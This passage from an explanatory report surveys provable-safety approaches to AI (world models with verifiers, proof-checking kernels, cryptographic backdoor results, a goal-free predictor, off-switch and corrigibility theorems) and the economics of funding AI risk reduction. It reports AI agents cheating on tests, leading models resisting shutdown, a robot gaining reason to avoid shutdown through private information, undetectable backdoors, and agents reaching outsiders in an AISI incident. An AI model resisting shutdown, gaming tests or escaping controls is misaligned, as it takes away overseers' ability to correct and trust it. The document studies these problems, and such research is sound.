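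Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second, and the specification forbids hitting a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the software reacts within half a second and that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car then covers at most 10 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. A verifier can therefore prove that the car never hits an obstacle it detects more than 50 metres away. The proof covers every road that fits the model, including roads that no tester tried. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 210 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but the road would no longer fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor that checks the assumptions during the drive, and a backup system that meets a simpler specification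 when the assumptions fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The weakest world models are implicit in the training data, while human experts can inspect stronger ones. Models near the top have been formally verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to short proofs that a person can read. For a strong guarantee, they want at least a calculation of how much the verifier has not yet covered. Near-complete control also needs this calculation, because it requires a stated limit on failures.

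Specifications are easy to write for some machines, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens or an AI chip with a remote off switch. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as user complaints, but a capable system might find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

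### The world model as the weak point

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system meets the specification in reality over *n* steps with probability at least

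(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The formula is sound, but using it requires knowing ε. The worst errors in a model tend to be ones its builders never considered, and those are hard to put a probability on.

Another of their replies is that an AI could only take over by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that nobody can inspect. The AI could also succeed with a rough model by correcting mistakes as it goes, while a proof must account for them in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model allow for a range of human reactions and that the verifier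 check every one. That makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, because few plans can be proved harmless if people might do almost anything.

Their best reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where people can criticise them. This is a good reason to build world models, although it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough. Engineers have written adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learned models whose error could be measured, and proposes agents that refine their model and their proofs together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier edition of the research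 agenda, was more reserved, describing world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct".

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into developing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, and made Dalrymple the programme's first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original plan was to place powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would release only outputs with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped to show that the approach was worth paying for in areas such as running an electricity grid, and so build agreement that powerful AI should not be deployed any other way.

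ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled a strand of work on specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the abilities the strand was meant to develop. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It writes on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it made this change because progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

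None of this refutes the mathematics, but the guarantee now covers the software that AI agents write, not the agents themselves. ARIA now wants fleets of agents to write software along with proofs that it is correct. A small trusted program called a kernel checks each proof. ARIA expects agents to find the kernel much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is a real advantage, since some agents often cheat on tests. An agent could still write software that meets a badly chosen specification, and Ammann expects people to focus on checking the specifications and the assumptions around them.

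### Guarantees in the limit

Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026, looks for reasons to be confident in a system before anyone trains it. One kind is an *asymptotic guarantee*. Resolution defines this as an assurance that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, provided that quantities such as training time and data are large enough. In symbols, for every tolerance δ above zero there is some amount of training *N* such that

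P(unsafe behaviour after *n* steps) ≤ δ for every *n* ≥ *N*.

Such proofs exist for some simple learners. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values if there are finitely many situations and actions, the learner keeps trying every action in every situation forever, and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. A language model keeps no such table, and it will never encounter most possible conversations.

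Resolution states that it is "not aiming to prove such guarantees for neural networks". It plans to assume certain things about training, prove that a method such as debate is safe under those assumptions, and then bring real training as close to them as possible. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if real training departs from the assumptions in a way that matters. Even where the guarantee applies, a limit theorem doesn't necessarily give a usable value of *N*, because the *N* required might take more computing power than exists on Earth.

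Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works, even in a toy setting where the AI has superhuman but limited skills. The existing proofs about debate assume more idealised players. One unsolved problem is that a long argument can contain an error that even the honest debater cannot find. Resolution adds that a method with a safe ideal outcome is no use if practical training never reaches that outcome.

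Irving's distrust of how training generalises comes partly from experience. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much.

### The cryptographic approach

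The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, opened in August 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to join them. They hope to do for AI safety what cryptography did for secret messages. People once invented ciphers, watched others break them, and patched them. Modern cryptographers start by defining security. Under a common definition, a cipher is secure if an eavesdropper who knows that a message is one of two candidates can hardly do better than guess which. They then prove that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. The guarantee holds against every attacker with realistic computing power, even one much cleverer than the designers, and people would want the same kind of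 guarantee against a superintelligence.

Goldwasser's earlier work with Noga Amit, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, shows how this might look for AI. They train a model to give each answer together with evidence that a small, trusted program can check. One of their tasks was finding the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the evidence is the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so nothing larger than 6 can divide both. The checker needs only a little arithmetic, and a wrong answer cannot pass, whatever the model's size or aims. If the training fails, the model gives answers that the checker rejects.

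RESI also expects impossibility results to show when researchers should restate a problem, and its founders have restated one this way before. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for wrong answers, that no efficient inspection will find. Two years later they and other colleagues showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct function *f* is linear and a model computes it correctly on 99% of inputs. To get *f*(*x*), a user picks a random input *r*, asks the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts. Each question on its own looks random, so the trigger is unlikely to appear in either, and the result is right at least 98% of the time for every *x*. The method requires linear or similar structure, and few of the tasks people give language models have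 it.

The approach is weakest where nobody can state the goal exactly. For example, "does not harm people" lacks the kind of precise definition that "divides both numbers" has. RESI counts finding precise definitions for such goals as part of its work. At its launch, it had not yet chosen its working groups' topics and leaders.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the danger comes from goals that AI systems pick up in training without anyone specifying them. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build "Scientist AI", which would make predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). Scientist AI is designed to keep the intelligence, omit the goals and restrict the affordances.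 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat all three as matters of degree, so the aim is to limit how much agency the system has.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software rewrites the training texts as records of who claimed what. "The Moon landing was fake" becomes "a member of this forum wrote on this date that the Moon landing was fake". The model then has to explain why someone wrote the sentence, and does not learn to write such sentences itself.
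2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all those records.
3. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster who earns a bonus when forecasts come true has a reason to make them come true, and the Predictor would have no such reason.
4. In use, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much an answer or action would raise the probability of a specified harm, and blocks it if the increase is too large. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

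Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of the harm by more than a set amount despite the guardrail. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

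P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short, because if the share is at most *C* × *R* in every band, it cannot be higher overall. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small.

For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental health chatbot has to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A real network could easily make all 10,000 errors for one reason, such as a blind spot for a particular style of manipulation. A network's errors often have a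 common cause, as in the experiment with insecure code, where narrow training changed a model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

They argue that *C* is small because training gives no signal that points towards harmful consequences. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. Tests could show that *R* is too large but could never certify that it is small. The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, maliciously worded questions and the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also don't provide an algorithm for the first step, rewriting the texts. LawZero's conclusion that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" goes further than a theorem with this many conditions can support.

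The results so far are theoretical. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing power, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

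### Systems that accept correction and shutdown

People could tolerate many other faults in a system that always let them switch it off. But most goals give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues described conditions under which a system would prefer to leave people able to switch it off.

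In their *off-switch game*, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, which may be negative. The robot doesn't know *U*. It can act immediately, which is worth E[*U*] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The theorem has three conditions:

- The robot's only aim is to make *U* as large as possible.
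- The person knows *U* and stops the robot exactly when *U* is negative.
- Waiting for the person costs nothing.

Under these conditions, letting the person decide is always at least as good as the alternatives:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Leaving the decision to the person is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action's value, *U*, could be positive or negative. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Leaving the decision to the person is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

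The result is fragile because real people make mistakes. With equal stakes, as here, the robot does better by deferring only if the person errs less often than it would by acting alone. A robot that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. The robot's incentive to accept shutdown therefore weakens as it becomes more confident, which is a problem for controlling a superintelligence.

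Private information causes a similar problem. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues showed that even a robot that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may do better by avoiding shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't. The condition about the robot's aim is the hardest to meet, because developers must already have given the robot the right goal. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more general version of the game as a way to write safety specifications, and warn that this approach has many of the difficulties of learning what people want from data.

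Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on the machine's uncertainty. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the agent breaks any of the safety rules over many steps, even if its learned scores and planning are imperfect. The limit becomes weaker as those errors grow. If an attacker can alter the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will stay obedient forever, but Nayebi shows that people can check this over a fixed number of steps.

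To use the theorem, developers would have to build an agent that actually chooses its actions by these five scores, which is not how they build today's language models. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had not finished a task.

### The strongest guarantee for a system of practical size

Some ordinary software already has strong guarantees. The core of the seL4 operating system has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Later proofs established that programs running on seL4 cannot read or change one another's data without permission. Ammann reports that components like this withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The proofs assume that the hardware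 behaves as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Klein's project also took about 20 person-years, and the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software. ARIA hopes AI will solve this problem.

For neural networks of practical size, the available guarantees are much narrower. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had an image classifier label many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and took the most common label. They proved that no change to the photograph below a certain size can alter the result, and they could calculate that size with high statistical confidence. For 49% of the test images in a standard collection, the label was correct and provably stayed correct under any change up to a small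 fixed limit. This guarantee applies to a network with millions of weights, but it covers only tiny changes to a picture. No comparable theorem shows that a large language model will not deceive people or resist shutdown.

The strongest guarantees available for such a model therefore cover its surroundings and some of its output. Its operators can isolate it with verified software and reject any program it writes that lacks a valid proof. These measures work whatever the model is trying to do, but they enforce only the limits that people set. Perfect isolation software would not have prevented AISI's July incident, because the agents reached outsiders through an internet connection the institute had deliberately left open.

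## What partial control is worth

No existing method gives near-complete control of a large language model, so a government that funds control research today is mostly paying for partial control. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what that might be worth. He assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it less likely to kill everyone.

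### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit its spread. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that similar spending to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

He doesn't put much weight on the analogy, and acknowledges that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. During the pandemic, people also had good reason to think staying apart would slow infections, whereas nobody knows nearly as well what would lower the risk from AI. The comparison is still useful for scale, since a Manhattan-scale programme, at 0.4% of GDP a year, would take ten years to cost as much as the pandemic response.

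Such large sums can be reasonable because people put a high value on staying alive. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based partly on how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

### Jones's model

In the model, a person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. After *T* years there is a single moment of danger, when everyone dies with probability δ(*x*). The rest of a survivor's life is worth *V*, which a factor β discounts because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximise

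*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit from consumption. Spending slightly more costs *u*′(*c*), the value of the lost consumption. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), and each unit of risk removed is worth β*V*. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk as follows:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*Nx*</sup>.

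Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, *N* is the number of people paying, and α measures how effective their money is. The mitigable share, φ, is the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. If full control is impossible, φ is less than 1. Putting this formula into the previous condition gives

*e*<sup>α*Nx*</sup> = α*N*φδ<sub>0</sub> × β*V*/*u*′(*c*).

In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is mitigable, and the danger comes after ten years. Jones assumes that spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk, which makes α*N* about 6.93. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption. This falls to about 122 once he allows for people being ten years older when the danger comes and discounts the future by 1% a year. He sets income at 1 and assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to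 someone who consumes half as much. The condition becomes

*e*<sup>6.93*x*</sup> = 4.23(1 − *x*)²,

and the solution is *x* = 0.158. The best policy is therefore to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This still leaves a 0.67% risk, made up of the 0.5% that no spending can remove and 0.17% that would cost too much to remove. If that is right, people should pay a great deal for control that leaves two-thirds of the danger in place.

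### How the answer depends on the mitigable share

The best amount to spend falls quickly as φ falls. Jones calculated the results for φ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the other two rows come from solving his equation.

| Mitigable share (φ) | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.97% |
| 0.20 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 0.50 | 15.8 | 0.67% |
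| 0.80 | 20.8 | 0.39% |

Below some value of φ, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. To find that value, set *x* to zero, so that the left side of the condition equals 1. Spending is worthwhile only if the right side is larger than 1, which requires

φ > 1/(6.93 × 0.01 × 122) ≈ 0.12.

Jones approximates by replacing 6.93 with 5 and rounding 122 to 120, which puts the threshold at about 0.17. At a mitigable share of 0.15, which is between this threshold and the exact one, the recommended spending is zero under the approximation but 2.7% of GDP a year under the exact equation.

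Just above the threshold, recommended spending rises steeply, reaching 0.4% of GDP (the size of a Manhattan-scale programme) when φ is about 0.122 and 1% when φ is about 0.129. For nearly all values of φ, recommended spending is therefore either zero or far more than a Manhattan-scale programme.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the mitigable share from 0 to 1, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The share of the mitigable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove varied from 0 to 99%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

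These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, not the probability that spending would be worthwhile. Each run also finds the best amount to spend when the inputs are known. A government has to choose without knowing them, and the average of the best amounts across runs may not be its best choice.

### A mismatch between costs and benefits

A more serious problem with these results is that the recommended programme would cost more than twice as much as its greatest possible benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones calculates that removing *all* of the mitigable risk would be worth only about 0.6 of a year's GDP.

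The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The value of α*N* includes a factor of ten because people pay for ten years, so the equation counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending. But it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it compares that benefit with the cost of only one year's spending.

According to a figure in Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline case. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of consumption, less than a third of what it costs.

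Counting all ten years of costs makes the right side of the condition ten times smaller:

*e*<sup>6.93*x*</sup> = 0.42(1 − *x*)².

No positive *x* satisfies this, because the left side is always above 1 and the right side is always below 1. The best amount to spend in the baseline case is therefore zero, even if all of the risk could be mitigated. Repeating the simulations on this basis would give zero in roughly five out of six runs.

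The corrected model still supports heavy spending on partial control if the risk is several per cent within a decade. With a 5% risk and the other inputs unchanged, the recommended spending is 8.3% of GDP a year, and the threshold for φ is about 0.24. The model doesn't support the stronger claim that a 1% risk is enough under Jones's baseline assumptions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a computer-security theorem by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb to the control of AI agents. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit follows from Jones's formula if all the costs are counted. In his baseline case, the mitigable risk is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, so the limit is about 22%, or 2.2% a year for ten years. That is far below 15.8% but well above the 0.4% of a Manhattan-scale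 programme. Whether a programme of that size is worth its cost depends on how much risk it removes.

### How much risk a programme would have to remove

A Manhattan-scale programme that ran for ten years would cost 4% of one year's GDP. If a life is worth 122 years of income, the programme breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.04/122, which is about 0.033 percentage points, or one in 3,000. Jones treats GDP and consumption as equal, and using actual GDP per head raises the required reduction to about one in 2,000.

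On the first figure, the programme would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk, or less than 1% of a 5% risk. Jones's baseline assumptions imply that it would fall short at a 1% risk. If spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of the mitigable risk, spending 4% of a year's GDP removes less than 3% of it. The total risk would fall from 1% to about 0.986%, less than half the reduction needed.

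Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument with more cautious assumptions in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They expect a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

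The package passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of its cost, so the result doesn't show that a hundred times more money for AI research would be well spent. The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit what people know about this one.

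### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the mitigable share, φ, or the effectiveness of spending. Jones sets both at one half in his baseline. The impossibility proofs give reasons to think that φ is below 1 for some systems, but they don't show whether it is closer to 0.99 or 0.05.

Jones's formula also assumes that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, so the first billion dollars do hardly more good than the hundredth billion. But funders usually try to pay for the most promising projects first. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated *New York Times* article, cites an estimate that the world spends only a little over $100 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. If the best projects still lack money, a modest increase could pass a cost-benefit test that spending 1% of GDP would fail.

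The size of the risk is just as uncertain. In 2023 thousands of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similar outcome, and 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But the risk in Jones's model is over about a decade, while the survey's general question had no time limit. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such numbers as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The objection matters here because recommended spending in the corrected model is zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at 5%. But it doesn't justify ignoring the danger, since deciding to spend nothing also relies on a guess about the risk.

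People's attitude to risk matters too. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who values extra consumption much less as people get richer tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow, while one who cares more about extra wealth tolerates much more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

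Finally, "mitigation" in the model means anything that lowers the risk at a cost. In the slides, Jones suggests slowing down, investing in safety research, and focusing on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. The cost could therefore be income people give up by building AI more slowly, and nothing in the model favors research over the other options.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. Gan's scenario assumes the risks and the rate of progress in safety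 research, so these results are estimates of what would happen if the research works well, not evidence that it does.

### Uncertainty about whether anything would work

Someone who doubts that research can help may still have reason to fund it. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee compares US military spending of about $800 billion a year with roughly $0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that anyone content with this ratio must believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk and be almost certain that most experts are wrong.

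Readers replied that this doesn't follow, because budgets should depend on what the next dollar achieves, and spending on a large danger is a poor use of money if it can't reduce the danger. Lee answers that if AI safety spending has an even chance of being as effective as military spending, then on average it is at least half as effective.

Lee's arithmetic is right, and it also applies to φ. For a fixed amount of spending, the benefit is proportional to φ, so a government that is unsure of φ can use its average. If the government thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing would help and a 20% chance that half of the risk is mitigable, the average is 0.1. With that average and a total risk of 1%, a ten-year Manhattan-scale programme would have to remove about a third of the mitigable risk to break even. Doubt about φ therefore lowers the programme's value but doesn't reduce it to zero. However,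 the 50% chance in Lee's argument is a guess, and one reader objected that only "concrete plans translate into a budget".

### Whether partial safety counts

Yampolskiy claims that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is at stake. If he is right, these calculations are pointless. He adds that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem.

Lowering the chance of extinction can be valuable even though he is right that nobody can be partly extinct. Having only one chance makes the odds more important. A person forced to play Russian roulette would pay a lot to have one of two bullets removed, even though the other would be just as deadly.

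A better argument for his conclusion concerns how a superintelligence might respond to partial control. Suppose a system has ten ways to escape and looks for all of them. If researchers close nine, it uses the tenth, so the chance of escape has not changed. Control would then be worth little until it was nearly complete, and Jones's smooth curve would be the wrong shape.

This argument applies best to restraints on a system that already works against people. Alignment research, by contrast, might lower the chance that a system tries to escape at all. No one knows in advance how many ways out exist, so closing nine of them raises the chance that none is left. Partial control could also prevent serious failures by weaker systems, but Jones leaves out this benefit because he counts only extinction.

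### One dangerous step or a risk every year

The value of partial control also depends on whether the danger comes once or keeps returning. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains this distinction, which probably originated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as building the first superintelligence. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, so it grows the longer the situation lasts. Jones models a step risk, so if spending lowers it from 1% to 0.67%, people who survive the step keep the benefit permanently.

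A state risk compounds, just as a low failure rate does over many tasks. A small annual chance of permanently losing control grows as follows:

| Annual risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Halving a 1% annual risk makes a large difference over a century but almost none over a millennium. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that eventual failure is certain if the annual risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk starts at about 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, the total risk over all future time equals about 20 years of risk at the starting level, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the total of all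 future risk is finite.

Yampolskiy's claim is therefore close to the truth if partial control never improves, but wrong if partial control lasts until something better replaces it. Suppose that near-complete control arrives after 20 years. If partial control cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% until then, the total risk over those years falls by almost half, from 18% to 9.5%.

The same arithmetic undermines a well-known argument for spending on very small reductions in risk. Bostrom estimated that at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives would lie ahead if humanity could survive on Earth for a billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this reduction must apply to the total risk over all ten million centuries. If the risk is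 the same in every century, even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of only about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the present risk above 10% per century, so Bostrom's tiny reduction would require making each century tens of thousands of times safer.

Thorstad's objection is weaker if the danger is concentrated in the next few decades, because a small reduction in risk now could then preserve most of the future. But the case for a Manhattan-scale programme holds even without counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, if the programme reduces the risk to people already alive by about one chance in 3,000.

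## What a Manhattan-scale programme would cost and contain

The break-even figure of one chance in 3,000 assumes a programme that spends 0.4% of US GDP every year for ten years. Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo spent at that rate for so long. Deborah Stine's 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives 0.4% as the share of GDP in each programme's most expensive year, whereas Chessen and Martell treat it as the rate for every year.

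### What the two programmes cost

In the table below, the costs at the time, the costs in 2008 prices and the peak shares come from Stine. The costs in 2026 prices are based on assumed inflation of about 50% since 2008. The average shares of GDP are each programme's total cost divided by US output over the same years. The staff numbers are the usual historical estimates.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
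|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 (5 years) | 1960–1973 (14 years) |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total in 2008 prices | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Total in 2026 prices | about $33 billion | about $150 billion |
| Average per year in 2026 prices | about $7 billion | about $10 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
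| Average share of GDP | about 0.2% | about 0.16% |
| People at the peak | about 130,000 | about 400,000 |

Published comparisons often mix these rows. Samuel Hammond, whose proposal the Foundation for American Innovation published in 2023, puts the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, while Chessen and Martell put it at $100 billion a year. Hammond's figure is a five-year total adjusted for inflation, and Chessen and Martell's is the peak year scaled to the size of today's economy. Both are slightly low. Stine's figures imply a total of about $30 billion in 2023 prices, and 0.4% of current US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, is about $130 billion. Because Stine rounds to one decimal place, the true peak shares could correspond to anything from about $110 billion to $145 billion.

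A "Manhattan Project for AI" could therefore mean $7 billion a year or $130 billion a year. The lower figure is roughly what the original would cost at today's prices, and the higher one reflects how big an effort it was for the country. Both are valid, but the lower one probably understates what a comparable research effort would cost, because scientists' pay has risen faster than prices.

Duration makes as much difference as the annual rate. Ten years at 0.4% of GDP would cost about $1.3 trillion, or 4% of one year's GDP. Relative to the economy, that is nearly twice the total cost of Apollo and about four times that of the Manhattan Project. A programme that matched the Manhattan Project's length and average spending, five years at 0.2% of GDP, would cost about 1% of one year's GDP and would need a quarter as much risk reduction as the ten-year programme to break even.

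Research was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost. According to the Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998), more than 80% of the money spent through 1945 went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the nuclear material. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs. Apollo also spent most of its money on hardware. In Stine's breakdown, the Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion, the command and service modules $3.7 billion and the lunar modules $2.2 billion, together nearly two-thirds of the total.

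The Manhattan Project's cost was also hard to foresee. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was about 15 times that.

### How the government ran them

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one main goal, and anyone could tell when it had been reached. The Manhattan Project had to make an atomic bomb. Apollo officially had five goals, including scientific exploration and American pre-eminence in space, but the goal of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back set the schedule.

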